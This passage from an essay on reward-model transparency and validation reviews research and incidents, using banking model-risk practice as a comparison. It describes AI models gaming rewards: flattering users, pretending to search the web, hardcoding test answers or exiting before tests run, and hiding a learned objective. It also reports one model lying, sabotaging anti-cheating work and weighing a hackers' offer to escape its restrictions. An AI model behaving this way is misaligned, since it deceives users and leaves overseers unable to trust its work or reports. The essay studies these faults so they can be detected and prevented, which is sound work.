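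The evidence is thin. Nadaf tested one pair of answers for each of three qualities on each model, six pairs in all. The library also gave conflicting results about flattery. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with agreement raised the Skywork model's reward, but the same model strongly penalised sycophantic answers in two test pairs. With so few pairs, the conflict could be due to chance. Still, it would be unwise to rely on internal contributions alone when telling a developer why an answer scored well.

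Internal methods do better when researchers use them to make a change and then check the scores. Fein and colleagues averaged the internal representation h over wordy answers, subtracted its average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then removed that direction from every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

On RewardBench 2, this correction cut the older model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked fairly well for uncertainty and for the order of options, but not for sycophancy. Making a model agree less with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right, presumably because its internal representation doesn't separate the two. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes a related approach, editing the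 weights w, and can target attributes including length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Named dimensions and rubrics as scorecards

A developer can also build the reward from named parts from the start, as the builder of a scorecard does. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 named objectives and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Anyone can see which objectives raised an answer's reward. But the same score on an objective may count for more with one prompt than with another, which doesn't happen on a scorecard.

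The larger difference is in what the labels mean. Anyone can look up "time since oldest account opened" in a credit report, so the only question is how many points it should earn. A "helpfulness" score is the output of another black box, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, splitting a reward into aspects doesn't explain why an answer got its score on any of them.

A label can therefore be wrong in a way that a scorecard's label rarely is. Suppose a developer makes a wrong answer sound more confident without changing anything else. If the score for "correctness" rises from 2.1 to 2.9, that dimension partly measures confidence. A report that an answer lost marks for correctness would then mislead the developer, even though the arithmetic was right. Developers could run this test on every dimension to check that its score changes with what its label describes and not with other things.

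There is some evidence that labels overlap. Nadaf calculated internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity and measured how similar they were, with 1 meaning identical. In ArmoRM, the similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95. Two dimensions with a similarity of 0.95 are nearly one dimension with two names, much like the overlapping late-payment inputs that Nair and colleagues grouped together in credit models.

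Some methods find the dimensions first and name them later. Duan and colleagues designed a reward model that adds up many numbered factors, most of them inactive for any given answer. GPT-5 read answers that activated the most important factors and suggested what those factors meant. *IR³* (2026) produces a "reward scorecard", which divides a reconstructed reward among features inside the model, each with a fixed weight. A name assigned afterwards is a hypothesis, even if the sums are exact. If GPT-5 calls a factor "clear reasoning" but the factor actually responds to numbered steps, the reward model would still give a wrong answer credit for numbering its steps.

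Features with a plain definition avoid much of this problem. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the length of the answer, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how similar it was to the prompt. They then explained the models' decisions with SHAP and LIME, the tools that FinRegLab tested on credit models. The best model's AUC reached 0.84, while none had exceeded 0.74 without the extra inputs. Length is unambiguous, but the toxicity score is itself a judgement. The model also combines these inputs with information from the text itself, and Oprea and Bâra found that each input had little effect alone and mattered more in combination, so a developer could not read off a fixed number of points for any of them.

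Rubrics have the clearest labels, but the grades are only as reliable as the model that gives them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, and these chose the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The judges compared whole answers rather than grading each criterion, but a judge with this tendency might well give a flattering answer a better grade for accuracy too.

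Researchers could test explanations of rubric rewards by planting a bias and checking whether the explanations reveal it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases of different strengths to rubric rewards to study training. An explanation method that missed a planted bias would not deserve much trust. No one can run this test on a finished reward model, because the true reasons for its scores are unknown.

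### What small open models can show about unreleased ones

Nearly all the reward models in these experiments are free to download and have between 0.4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. That has changed a little, since one of the five models Fein and colleagues tested came from the Allen Institute for AI, a large nonprofit laboratory. But outsiders still can't examine the reward models behind the leading commercial systems.

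Particular findings transfer poorly even between open models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a reward model that preferred answers containing the keyword "AI" to similar answers without it 76.9% of the time, while four other open reward models more often preferred the answers without it. The length bias runs in opposite directions in older and newer models. Part of the variation comes from the language model a reward model is built on, whose biases it inherits, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Two companies could therefore train on the same comparisons and get different faults. We can't use these results to estimate the size or even the direction of any bias in an unreleased reward model.

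These results are better evidence that an untested reward model probably has biases of this general kind. Every model that Fein and colleagues tested was sycophantic to some degree, including one that led the RewardBench 2 rankings. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each had some of these faults. Newer models have replaced all three, and their makers may have fixed some of the problems, so the tests are worth repeating. Only the companies can repeat them on the judges and reward models they use in training.

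The methods should transfer more easily than the findings. Adding and removing a behaviour requires only the scores, so a laboratory could let an outsider test a reward model without handing over its weights, which methods like Nadaf's require. The same test would work on an AI judge that gives a numerical score, although judges are noisy, so the tester would need to score each version several times. RewardExplainer learns from one reward model's scores, so a laboratory would have to train its own version. He and colleagues report that training the smaller explainers took about three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

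## What happens when a model is trained on a faulty signal

Tests of a finished reward model measure how it scores a fixed set of answers. But during training, the language model keeps writing new answers, and the kinds that score well become more common. An error that rarely matters in ordinary answers can therefore do a lot of damage once training favors answers that score well because of it.

### Measuring over-optimisation

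To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of answers throughout training, and paying people to judge them all would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

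They then optimised a language model against these smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

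gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL again measures drift from the original language model. α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
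| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it for values up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved gold scores. A penalty for drifting didn't improve them and worked much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also show that ordinary random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in the gold score. With noise alone, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the reward model's score.

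The best recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They wanted to know how much the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting model can be no larger than roughly:

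σ √( 2 × min{ K, log M } )

σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and K is the amount of drift the developer allows. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if K is the smaller of the two, and allowing more drift doesn't help if log M is.

Their experiments fitted this formula well. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 57% for M itself. Log M without the square root did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth in peak scores. If the peak gain were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Buying more comparisons is therefore an expensive way to make a reward model safe to train against.

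Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written instead of training the model, so training may produce errors they did not see. Another option is to collect new human feedback during training and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

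### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Optimising for a faulty signal doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation selects.

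*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong only about the best answers with others that are wrong only about the worst. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers correctly, except that it puts the best ten in reverse order. It gets 45 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.1%, but the answer it scores highest is the tenth best. If it reverses the worst ten instead, its accuracy is the same and it still picks the best answer. A developer who checks only average accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases. The validation test should give extra weight to high-scoring answers, including new ones from the model being trained.

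Even simple checks during training can catch a severe fault early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of 476, while the reward rose.

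A developer who compared the answers with the known correct ones could have stopped this run after a tenth of the training. This comparison corresponds to outcomes analysis in banking. It was quick because the questions had known answers, which most tasks that rely on a reward model lack. Reasons for individual scores might have hinted at the problem if they had mentioned citations or jargon, but they couldn't have shown that accuracy was falling.

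### The auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the reward was imperfect and could measure the damage. An auditor may have only the trained model and no idea what went wrong. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment on this problem by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They taught a version of Claude about these errors through documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the errors, holding back a few for testing, and to hide what it was doing when asked.

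The model also exploited the errors that training had never rewarded. It seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, which it pursued by doing anything it had read that they scored highly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They removed every training example in which any of five chosen errors applied, and their model still learned to exploit those five.

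Reasons for individual scores would have exposed the rewarded errors fairly easily. Anyone who read "contains chocolate" as the reason for a pasta recipe's high score would suspect a fault, and an intervention test could confirm it. But no list of reasons could have included the five errors that Sheshadri and colleagues held back, because no score in training depended on them. Finding those errors required studying the trained model.

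Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

One technique was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned not to reveal its hidden objective only when writing as the assistant. According to Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans", though only 1.2% of these samples revealed anything about the errors. Asking the model to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour raised this to 11.4%. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name.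 Some of these patterns were active when the model was pursuing its hidden objective, even in response to innocent questions.

### What training data and model internals are worth to an auditor

All three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which helped more. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. To succeed, the agents needed both tools for searching the training data by meaning and tools for examining the model's internals. The researchers had used this task to develop the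 agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

The replication gives only weak support for looking inside a model. The Llama model had been trained to conceal its secret, and questioning it revealed almost nothing, even when the questioner knew the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal pattern that was active when the model exploited several quite different errors, for example by recommending films or adding pointless decimal places. But the same pattern was active on ordinary text about chemistry and technology, and nobody tested whether an auditor who didn't know the secret would have understood it.

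A larger experiment gave less favourable results for examining model internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They asked an AI agent to find the behaviour and counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
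|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model writing texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model setting up the simulated-user technique | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second model writing the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. With these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

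This may explain part of the conflict with the auditing game, because Anthropic's model had also learned about its errors from documents. A model that picks up a fault from a bad reward usually learns it from the answers that scored well, without a written description of the error, so its internals may be harder to interpret than those of the model in the game. The agent in *AuditBench* also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use the evidence from its tools well, so skilled people might do better.

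None of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, so its results don't weaken the case for giving auditors access to that data. If training rewarded chocolate in recipes, auditors could find the excess in the rewarded recipes, however well the model has learned to deny favoring chocolate.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

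OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

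Changing the weights can make the combined reward favor flattery even if no signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than an honest one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.6 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20 lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 higher. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the reversal, so a validator would need to test the combined reward.

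Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

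The trial with users was a poor check on the new signal. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, along with usage and side-by-side preferences, so the company was partly grading the model by the measure it had just started to reward. A bank would make a similar mistake if it judged a scoring model by how pleased its sales staff were. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they couldn't stop the release. By the criteria in the 2011 banking guidance, they had skill and some independence but not enough standing.

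A validation test would probably have caught this fault before release. OpenAI could have compared the combined reward for flattering and honest versions of the same answer, or measured how often the updated model agreed with users who were wrong. Breaking down individual rewards by signal could also have helped, if somebody had noticed how much flattering answers gained from user feedback. The thumbs-up itself would have explained little, because a user who presses it doesn't say whether the answer was correct or merely pleasant.

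Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

### Cheating that spread beyond the rewarded tasks

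The faulty reward favoured flattery. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, a faulty reward also led to misconduct it had never favoured. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it in real programming environments where it could pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, and it soon cheated constantly.

The model also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, the model lied about its goals, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues in test scenarios and tried to undermine the researchers' work against cheating. In one test, hackers offered to free it from its restrictions if it gave them secret access to a system. It refused, but its written reasoning showed that it did so because the risk of being caught was too high. An auditor who saw only the refusal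 would have thought the model had behaved well.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently replicated the central finding with Llama 3.3, using 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. As the model learned to cheat, its misconduct in unrelated scenarios increased. Misconduct did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and fixing the weaknesses in the tests also prevented the increase.

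Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also largely prevented the spread, although the model still cheated. Anthropic had found the same, and The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict prohibitions had the opposite effect. One explanation is that a model rewarded for behavior it regards as wrong learns to do wrong more generally. But another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission.

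Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses. Its answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged. Yet it afterwards scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. An auditor who relied on a model's stated views could therefore be misled.

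In these experiments, the reason for each reward would have been "passed all the tests", which is accurate but doesn't reveal the fault. Validating the tests would have been more useful. A developer can submit a program that only exits early and see whether it earns the reward. Tasks that are impossible to solve honestly also work well as checks, because any pass is a sign of cheating.

Examining the tests could not have revealed that cheating would spread to other misconduct. Developers have to look for that in the trained model, which they can do before release. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic thinks standard safety evaluations can currently detect the misconduct in its study, but says this could change as models become more capable.

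### Two faults that OpenAI traced to rewards

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Researchers then compared answers that contained creature words, such as "goblin", with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words.

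This comparison is weaker than an intervention test, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness. Still, the explanation is convincing because goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the model also began to mention goblins more often without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused some of the model's answers as training examples. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit even though it never included the Nerdy personality. An audit limited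 to GPT-5.5's current rewards could have missed the source of the habit.

Reasons for individual scores would have helped more in this case than in the others. A method like RewardExplainer, which doesn't choose reasons from a preset list, might have shown that an answer scored well because it compared a software bug to a goblin. One such reason would have looked harmless on its own, so the developer would also have had to count reasons across thousands of answers. OpenAI instead found the fault through later observation, mostly by users and employees.

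The second case also concerned GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in an online forum by the commenter Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. This accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a safety report on a later model, includes a test for a closely related behaviour and confirms that GPT-5.1 had it.

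Here a reason such as "used the web tool" would have been accurate and quite revealing, because a reader could have checked whether the tool had found anything. According to the quoted passage, tests based on real conversations with the earlier GPT-5 can also expose new kinds of misbehaviour like this before release. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers report running a new model in simulated use to predict how often it will misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, their predictions were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons.

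The numbers are small, but the approach addresses a weakness in the GPT-4o tests, which did not cover the behaviour that mattered. However, old conversations may not represent what people will do next. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

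## What reason and validation rules for reward models could and could not achieve

The main AI safety laws in the US and Europe do not specifically require developers to explain a reward model's scores or have anyone test the model. Some of their rules come close, and a regulator could build on them. Credit notices and bank validation suggest what further duties might look like, and known cases of faulty rewards give some idea of what those duties would catch.

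### What AI laws require about training signals

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Few faults in a reward would meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control. Computing power spent on reinforcement learning counts toward the law's threshold, but developers need not disclose what they rewarded.

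The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties but requires the framework to cover each topic "in detail". Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance with the law and their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the version that the state Senate passed, auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They would have a reason to examine a reward model only if the developer's compliance depended on it.

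A developer could create that dependence itself. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation group METR, notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in its framework. If a developer promised to have its reward models independently tested, California could enforce the promise, and an Illinois auditor could check a similar one. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a good reason not to make the promise.

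The European Union comes closest to asking about rewards directly. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, their key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A full answer would list every training signal, but a developer might write only "helpful, honest and safe answers", which describes almost any company's intentions. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, which explains how to comply, the EU's AI Office can see this kind of information only when it asks and gives a reason.

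Developers of the most capable models can also sign the code's safety chapter, reproduced in AI Act Documents. Signatories must send the AI Office a report that includes a high-level description of each model's training and a specification of how the model should behave. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too. They may receive relevant training data and access to the model's internal activity where appropriate, but they assess the risks of the trained model, not the reward used to train it.

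| | What the developer must describe | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risks | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, in detail | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | How it manages catastrophic risks | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Training methods, design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for | Outside tests of the trained model, with exceptions |

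### Why accurate reasons can fail to predict what training amplifies

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus 0.3 for each flattering phrase. An answer with a quality of 7 and one flattering phrase scores 7.3, and an answer with a quality of 4 and no flattery scores 4.0. Quality explains 3.0 of the 3.3-point gap, or 91%. A developer who read the reasons for this score would correctly conclude that the reward model mainly rewards quality.

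Now suppose training moves the first answer to a quality of 8 with 20 flattering phrases.

| | Quality | Flattering phrases | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Better answer before training | 7 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Better answer after training | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |

The reward has risen by 6.7 points, of which quality explains 1.0 and flattery explains 5.7, or 85%. The reward model has not changed, and the reasons given before training were accurate. They described how two existing answers differed, while the effect of training depends on how far and how easily the language model can change each feature. Adding compliments is easier than improving an answer that is already good. Four extra compliments earn 1.2 points, so training would favour them even if they lowered the answer's quality by a full point.

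An intervention test would detect the bonus, because adding one flattering phrase raises the score by 0.3. A reviewer might still dismiss such a small effect. Adding 5, 10 and 20 phrases would be more informative, because it would show whether the score keeps rising. If the bonus stopped after two phrases, flattery could add at most 0.6 points, and the fault would matter much less.

The example is deliberately simple. A penalty for drifting from the original model would make 20 compliments less likely, and nobody can observe true quality so clearly. But credit scores have had the same problem. Authorised-user accounts did little harm to scoring models until companies began to sell them. An accurate list of reasons from before those sales would not have predicted the harm.

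### Four possible duties

The four duties assessed below adapt lending practices to training signals. None of the laws and proposals discussed here contains them in this form.

| Duty | Closest practice in lending | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of training signals and their purposes | A bank's model inventory | Annex XI of the EU AI Act |
| Give tested reasons for a sample of scores | Principal reasons in an adverse action notice | None |
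| Have independent people validate the signals, and later the trained model | Model validation, including outcomes analysis | Outside evaluations under the EU code |
| Record changes and incidents | The records that Massachusetts requires Earnest to keep | Report updates and incident reports under the EU code |

### An inventory of training signals

An inventory would list every signal used to train a model, with its purpose, source, weight in the total reward and known weaknesses. For a signal based on users' ratings, the entry might read: "Rewards answers that users find useful. Source: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Known weakness: users also reward flattery. Safeguard: the main reward model." Anyone proposing to change the weights would then see that the main reward model was also limiting flattery, a warning that could have helped OpenAI's staff before the GPT-4o update.

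The inventory should also record whether developers reused a model's answers to train later models. Such a record would have helped with the goblin habit that appeared in GPT-5.5.

The main readers would be the developer's staff and the people who validate the reward signals. Outside auditors and regulators could see the full version, and the public might get a summary. People refused credit get individual reasons because they can act on them, but a chatbot user could do little with a list of reward weights.

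An inventory can't reveal weaknesses nobody knows about. It records each signal's intended purpose, which may differ from what the signal rewards. But if that purpose is written down in advance, a validator can test the signal against it.

Keeping an inventory should take fairly little work for a developer with well-organised training code. Deciding what counts as one signal is harder. A developer may use a different software test or rubric for each of many tasks, and listing them all would produce a document that nobody reads. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* warns that companies could hide important information by disclosing large amounts of less important information. Grouping the signals would shorten the list, but a broad group could hide a single faulty test. Lenders face the same choice when they group inputs into reasons.

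The inventory would become a formality if every entry gave its purpose as "improve helpfulness", much as a lender might tick the nearest phrase on a checklist. One remedy is to require each entry to include a few bad answers that the signal must score low, and the scores it gave them. Inventing a revealing bad answer takes more thought than writing a vague purpose, and an auditor can rerun the signal to check the scores.

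Auditors would also need to look for signals missing from the list. A model specification, which sets out how a model should behave, can have similar omissions. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that a regulator can find them by comparing the specification with the developer's other statements. If the developer tests its model for flattery, for example, it presumably intends the model not to flatter. An auditor could likewise ask why such a developer has no signal that penalises flattery. With access to the training code, the auditor could also check directly whether the list omits any signal.

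### Tested reasons for a sample of scores

Under the second duty, a developer would explain a sample of its reward model's scores and check each explanation with an intervention test. The developer's staff, its validators and outside auditors would again read the explanations, looking for patterns across the sample because one odd reason seldom means much.

A small sample can reveal a common fault. If a suspicious reason applies to 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. If the explanation method detects the reason only half the time, the sample needs about 600 answers for the same chance of finding it. Even RewardExplainer's best version failed about half the time, so a developer would need to discard many explanations. Three explanations for each of 600 pairs of answers, with two rewrites per explanation, would take 3,600 rewrites, which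 is little work for a company that trains large models. AI judges would take more work to test because their scores vary, so each version would need to be scored several times.

As in lending, the reasons would depend heavily on the comparison used. Before training, a developer can only compare one answer with another, which ranks quality first in the flattery example. During training, the developer can compare the model's new answer with its answer to the same prompt before training, which ranks flattery first in the example, with 5.7 of the 6.7 points. A rule should therefore require both comparisons and focus on the highest-scoring answers, since training makes those more common.

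A duty to give reasons for reward scores could catch faults visible in the text, such as rewarding creature words or showy use of a web tool. It would do little to catch cheating on automatic checks, because a program that passes by cheating gets the same reason as one that passes legitimately. It also could not reveal errors that had not affected any score, like those the researchers held back in the auditing game.

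A developer could formally satisfy the rule by choosing a method that produces harmless-sounding reasons. "Warm and encouraging tone" might pass every test when "flatters the user" would have worried a reviewer. The developer could also explain many answers and report only the reassuring explanations. Auditors can limit this by choosing the sample of answers themselves and having the developer fix the method, the comparisons and the categories of reasons in advance. They should also see the explanations that failed, because a high failure rate means nobody understands the scores very well.

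### Validation before training and after it

The third duty would require people who did not build the reward signals to test them before a large training run and then test the trained model. It has the strongest case because these tests check whether the reward is good as well as whether someone can describe it.

Before training, validators would test the combined reward as well as each signal. They could compare flattering and honest versions of the same answer, exaggerate suspicious features and submit programs that cheat. They could also order a small trial run and measure how the answers changed. A bank can't easily do the same, because it would have to lend real money and wait to see how borrowers adapt to a new score. In the experiment with legal questions, validators would have seen the fall in accuracy in a short trial.

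After training, validators should judge the model with measures independent of the reward used to train it. These could include questions with known answers, reviews by experts who have not seen the reward's scores, and tests for misconduct in unrelated situations. If the reward has risen and the independent measures have not, the developer has probably over-optimised for the reward.

The results should go to someone who can stop the training run or the release, with a copy to the board and to any outside auditor. The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no such power. As in banking, a good sign that validators have standing would be that the company has changed something because of their work.

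Validation would miss faults that the validators share with the people who built the reward. If experts also prefer confident answers, their ratings will not reveal a bias towards confidence. Validation may also miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations or that a model has learned to hide. A clean result applies only to the model and signals that the validators tested.

This is also the most expensive of the four duties. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the surrounding systems and of company governance. They rate model audits highest for cost and friction with releases, because these audits need scarce specialists, secure access and repeated tests. The results also go out of date fastest.

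According to one estimate, major models come out about every 110 days. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about a quarter of that cycle. Two full rounds for every model would take about half of it. A reasonable rule would therefore require quick, mostly automatic tests of the reward signals before each large training run and save the longer evaluation for the trained model.

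Validation could become a formality if developers always ran the same tests. They would adjust their rewards until they passed, and the tests would lose their value, as a benchmark does when models train on its questions. Validators need to keep some tests hidden from developers and replace those tests regularly.

### Records of changes and incidents

The last duty is to log every significant change to the training signals and every fault traced to them. A useful entry for a change would give the old and new weights, the reason for the change, the tests run and who approved it. An entry for a fault would add how the company discovered it and which other models might have inherited it.

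Parts of this already exist in Europe. Signatories to the EU code's safety chapter must update their model report if further training materially changes the model's tendencies, and explain each update in a changelog. After a serious incident, they must report a root cause analysis that covers the factors behind the model's harmful outputs. Those factors could easily include a faulty reward.

However, a serious incident means something like a death, a major security breach or serious harm to someone's health. The goblin habit would not qualify, though the flattering GPT-4o might have if it had seriously harmed a user's mental health. OpenAI learned something about how rewards fail from both cases, and a rule limited to serious incidents would let each company choose whether to share such lessons. The code helps a little by requiring signatories to report any patterns of near misses that seem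 connected to a serious incident.

Records would help the developer's own investigators most, followed by auditors and regulators. Once somebody notices strange behaviour, records would shorten the search for the cause and show the company which of its other models to check. They would not prevent a new kind of fault, and they can't include one that nobody has noticed.

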